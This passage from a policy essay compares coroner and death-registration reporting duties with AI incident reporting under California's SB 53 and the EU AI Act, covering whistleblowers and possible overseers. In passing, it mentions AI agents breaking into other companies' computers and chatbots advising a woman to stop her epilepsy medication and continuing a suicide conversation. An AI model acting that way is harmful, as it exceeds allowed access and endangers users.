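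Northern Ireland compromises between giving the duty to one official and giving it to everybody. The *Coroners Act (Northern Ireland) 1959* places it on the people most likely to be near the body. Guidance from Northern Ireland's Department of Justice has separate sections for funeral directors and care homes. An undertaker preparing a body may notice a bruise that the doctor missed or chose not to mention.

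The argument for a named duty holder is mostly practical. A government can train registrars, give them a form and check their records, and it knows whom to hold responsible for a missed report. It can do little of this with the general public. But a duty on everyone also covers people who know what the named person hides or never learns, such as a nurse who watched a surgeon make a mistake.

Evidence from Victoria suggests that a general duty to report may add little. Everyone there already had that duty when Neate and colleagues counted 320 reportable deaths that doctors had failed to report in a year. Nobody else had reported those deaths either, until clerks at the death registry found them. Many of the families probably did not know that a broken hip could make a death reportable.

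The general duty doesn't seem to have overwhelmed the coroner with reports either. The Coronial Council of Victoria's *Review of Reportable Deaths in Victoria* (2020) gives 6,757 reported deaths in 2018–19 out of about 40,000, or roughly 17%. The share in England and Wales was about 40% at the time. The comparison is loose because the two jurisdictions define reportable deaths differently, but it fits the suspicion that most people don't know about the duty or leave it to doctors.

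### Developers and deployers

An AI developer is in much the same position as the treating doctor. Its engineers hold the logs and can rerun the model, but a report could bring a fine, a lawsuit or bad publicity. The deployer is more likely to see the harm, though it may not know the cause.

Suppose an ambulance service uses an AI system to rank emergency calls, which the EU AI Act treats as a high-risk use. The system ranks a man with chest pain too low, the ambulance comes late and he dies. The ambulance service knows about the death but blames a shortage of crews. The developer could look up the ranking but has no reason to, because nobody has told it that the man died. The doctor correctly certifies the cause of death as a heart attack.

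SB 53 puts the whole duty to report on the frontier developer. The law doesn't require an ambulance service to tell anyone, including the developer, about such a death. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it never starts if the developer doesn't hear about it.

One advantage of California's approach is that the state has very few companies to supervise. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI. The number has probably grown since, but it is still small enough for one official to contact every company directly.

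The EU AI Act divides the duty between provider and deployer. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a deployer that identifies a serious incident has 24 hours to tell the provider, the importer or distributor, and the authorities (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, 2025). If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, its obligations pass to the deployer. These include investigating the incident, which a deployer such as an ambulance service could hardly do properly without the provider's logs.

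Hearing from both the deployer and the developer has some value because each would rather the fault lay with the other. The Commission's draft report form includes a question about other reporting duties for the incident, which could help an authority match the accounts. But the deployer's duty begins only when it identifies a serious incident, and the ambulance service in the example has not connected the death with the AI system. Providers must also monitor their systems after selling them, which might reveal the case later.

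A legislature could borrow from regulation 41(2) and require the developer and the deployer each to check that the other had reported an incident, or else report it. A stricter version, based on Queensland's rule for care providers, would require the developer to report even if it believed the deployer already had. The agency would receive some duplicates, but neither company could blame the other for its own failure to report.

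Dividing the duty makes it harder to set a fair penalty, because a deployer may miss an incident innocently. For unreported deaths, Middleton and Buist recommend one offence with a low fine and no need to prove intent, and a more serious offence for deliberate failures. An ambulance service that overlooked the ranking would face only the low fine, while a developer that knew about it and chose not to report it would risk the heavier penalty.

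Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act has anything as strong as the registrar's hold. After a report in California, the developer can carry on as before while the Office of Emergency Services reads it. The AI Act's nearest equivalent is its rule against altering a system in ways that could affect a later inquiry. Freshfields lists the draft guidance's examples, which include overwriting datasets, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files. The rule protects evidence, but the provider only has to inform the authorities before making such a change, whereas a registrar had to wait for an answer.

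A stronger rule could stop a developer from restoring the affected function until the agency had acknowledged the report. If hospitals or banks relied on the function, this delay would do far more harm than a late death registration. The agency would need to respond within a day or two, and the hold would have to lapse if it did not.

### Reports from the public

Members of the public can send California a report, but they will often be unable to answer two of the required questions. According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA, the state must ask why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

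The Office of Emergency Services does not have to review reports from the public, and it can leave unreviewed reports out of its annual summary. Hugging Face, which discovered the July break-in before OpenAI knew about it, would presumably have had to report it as a member of the public. The Legislature could require the office to review reports from certain outsiders, such as hospitals and companies that a model has attacked, without making it investigate every complaint.

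In the European Union, anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. But someone harmed by a system that complied with the Act may have no breach to complain about.

### Whistleblowers at AI companies

Employees have information that the public lacks, and SB 53 gives some of them a limited version of the registrar's power to check. The Institute for Law & AI reads the law as protecting any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company failed to report a critical safety incident and tells the authorities. Reporting is optional for the employee, whereas regulation 41(2) required the registrar to act.

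A smaller group, called covered employees, can also report dangers that involve no breach of the law. These are the people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The company must not retaliate against them for reporting if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. This list does not include the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the company's own incident reports.

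Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns. They must update the employee monthly on what they are doing about the concern, and share disclosures at least quarterly with officers and directors, except any the employee has accused.

The main criticism is that these rules protect too few people. Besides employees, earlier drafts covered contractors and board members, but amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 removed both groups, according to San Francisco Public Press. The institute notes that AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, and that outside evaluation firms get no protection. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower coverage, telling San Francisco Public Press that the sponsors had tried to balance public safety against the companies' fears about trade secrets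 and unfair accusations.

Critics also object to the size of the danger an employee must identify. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, said whistleblowers would need "a crystal ball" to predict that much damage. On the institute's reading, a risk of 49 deaths would be too small. The law can protect employees before anyone is hurt, because it covers reports of danger, although San Francisco Public Press describes it as protecting them only after harm has occurred. But an employee who foresees a disaster too small to qualify has to find some breach of the law to report.

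An OpenAI engineer who told the state about the July break-in, for example, would have been revealing an incident that the company probably had no duty to report. To be sure of protection, the engineer would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law or, if they had a safety job, that there was a catastrophic danger. Few people would want to argue in court against their employer that they had met either condition.

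The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating and up to $1 million for failing to report an incident. Employees can also sue, and once they show that their disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, however, unclear remedies and the many qualifications are likely to make cases long and expensive.

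Out of Control's *More on SB 53* argues that SB 53's whistleblower provisions have serious side effects and that California already had significant general protections for whistleblowers. Those older protections cover all employees, but only when they report illegal conduct. Without SB 53, a safety engineer who reported a catastrophic but lawful danger would have had less protection.

The EU's whistleblower directive applies to breaches of the AI Act and protects more people, including contractors and, as the institute points out, the whistleblower's family. Protecting family members matters in places like the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

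### Who could act as a registrar for AI

The registrar heard about every death, had no stake in the outcome and could delay something the family needed. No official hears about every AI incident, so a legislature would have to find someone in a similar position or create such a role. The table compares four candidates with the registrar.

| Candidate | What it would see | Its stake | What it could hold up |
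|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Claims against the companies it insures | Pays if the company is liable | Payment to the company |
| Hospital | Injuries and deaths, but seldom the AI system behind them | May have used the system itself | Very little |
| Cloud provider | Computing use and some security alerts | Sells computing power to the developer | The developer's access to computers |
| Coroner | Deaths that somebody refers | None | Registration of the death, but not use of the system |

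The most convincing hold could be on insurance payments to the developer. A law could bar an insurer from reimbursing a developer for a serious claim until the developer showed that it had reported the incident. The victim should still be paid in the meantime, so that the hold doesn't penalize them. However, some harm never leads to a claim, and a company rich enough to train frontier models may choose to carry much of the risk itself instead of insuring against it.

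Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, would be useful mainly for reporting security incidents. They might notice a model making unusual connections to other companies' computers, as the agents did in July. They would not normally know that a chatbot had given somebody dangerous medical advice, and customers would have good reason to object if providers read conversations to find out. Providers could also cut off a developer that failed to file a report, but that penalty would be too drastic.

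Hospitals see many of the people who get hurt, but staff would have to ask whether AI was involved. A doctor treating an overdose could ask where the patient got the dosing advice, much as doctors already ask about other medicines. Doctors would then find cases that developers never hear about, although patients may be too embarrassed to answer honestly.

### Inquests that mention AI

Coroners are the most natural choice to report deaths, because they are independent and already investigate how people died. In England and Wales, they must also warn others by sending a prevention of future deaths report if an investigation reveals a risk of other deaths and the coroner believes that somebody should act on it (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *FAQs*, 2022). The coroner can raise the concern but cannot recommend a particular remedy.

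Guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026) describes the threshold for concern as relatively low, and the danger need not have caused the death under investigation. A coroner who found worrying advice in a chatbot conversation could therefore write to the chatbot's developer without deciding whether the advice had contributed to the death. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, by contrast, a provider's duty to report requires at least a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. The recipient of a coroner's report has 56 days to reply, and the Chief Coroner normally publishes both the report and the reply, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*.

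At least one coroner has hesitated to use this power against an AI company. In a case reported in March 2026, Christopher Wilkinson held an inquest into the death of a man who had asked ChatGPT about suicide. Wilkinson said the software had seemed to show some concern but had not stopped the conversation. According to an extract published by Patient Safety Learning (2026), he was worried about the impact of AI software but felt unable to act because of its growing scope. The duty has no exemption for large or spreading risks, so another coroner might have written to OpenAI.

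An AI system can also appear in an inquest without any sign that it did harm. A coroner in Bolton recorded an open conclusion on the death of a 23-year-old woman, whose cause of death the pathologist could not determine. The last activity on her phone was a series of messages asking ChatGPT for help, according to Particle.news' *Coroner Leaves Cause Unresolved in Bolton Woman's Death*. Police found no other contacts, so the messages may reflect her isolation more than anything the chatbot did.

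The coroner in that case knew about ChatGPT because the police had examined the phone, which they cannot always do. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Leo Barber*, a coroner's report from October 2025, concerns a death to which a website had contributed. Police could trace Leo's online activity only because his parents supplied what they believed were his usernames and passwords. Without those details, the coroner wrote, the investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete". Police could find a private conversation with a chatbot just as hard to access.

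Relatives and professionals may not know that a chatbot conversation exists. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Sophie Rottenberg, an American woman who died at 29, told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. An investigator could have interviewed all of them without learning about the chatbot.

A suicide will normally reach a coroner or an equivalent official, but other deaths linked to AI may look natural. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of a woman with epilepsy, who say ChatGPT coached her to stop taking the medication her doctor had prescribed. A doctor who didn't know about the chatbot could attribute such a death to epilepsy, and in England and Wales might have no reason to notify the coroner.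 Only the developer would have a record of the advice, unless the family found it on her phone or computer.

Even when coroners find that a chatbot was involved in a death, each usually sees only the deaths in one area. Every year, Ontario's Chief Coroner assigns coroners to review the previous year's accidental deaths of construction workers, look for common causes and recommend ways to prevent more. Coroners could review deaths involving AI in the same way, comparing conversations from different inquests to see whether the same model had given the same bad advice. This would work only if coroners recorded the name of the AI system in each case, and it would miss any incident in which nobody died.
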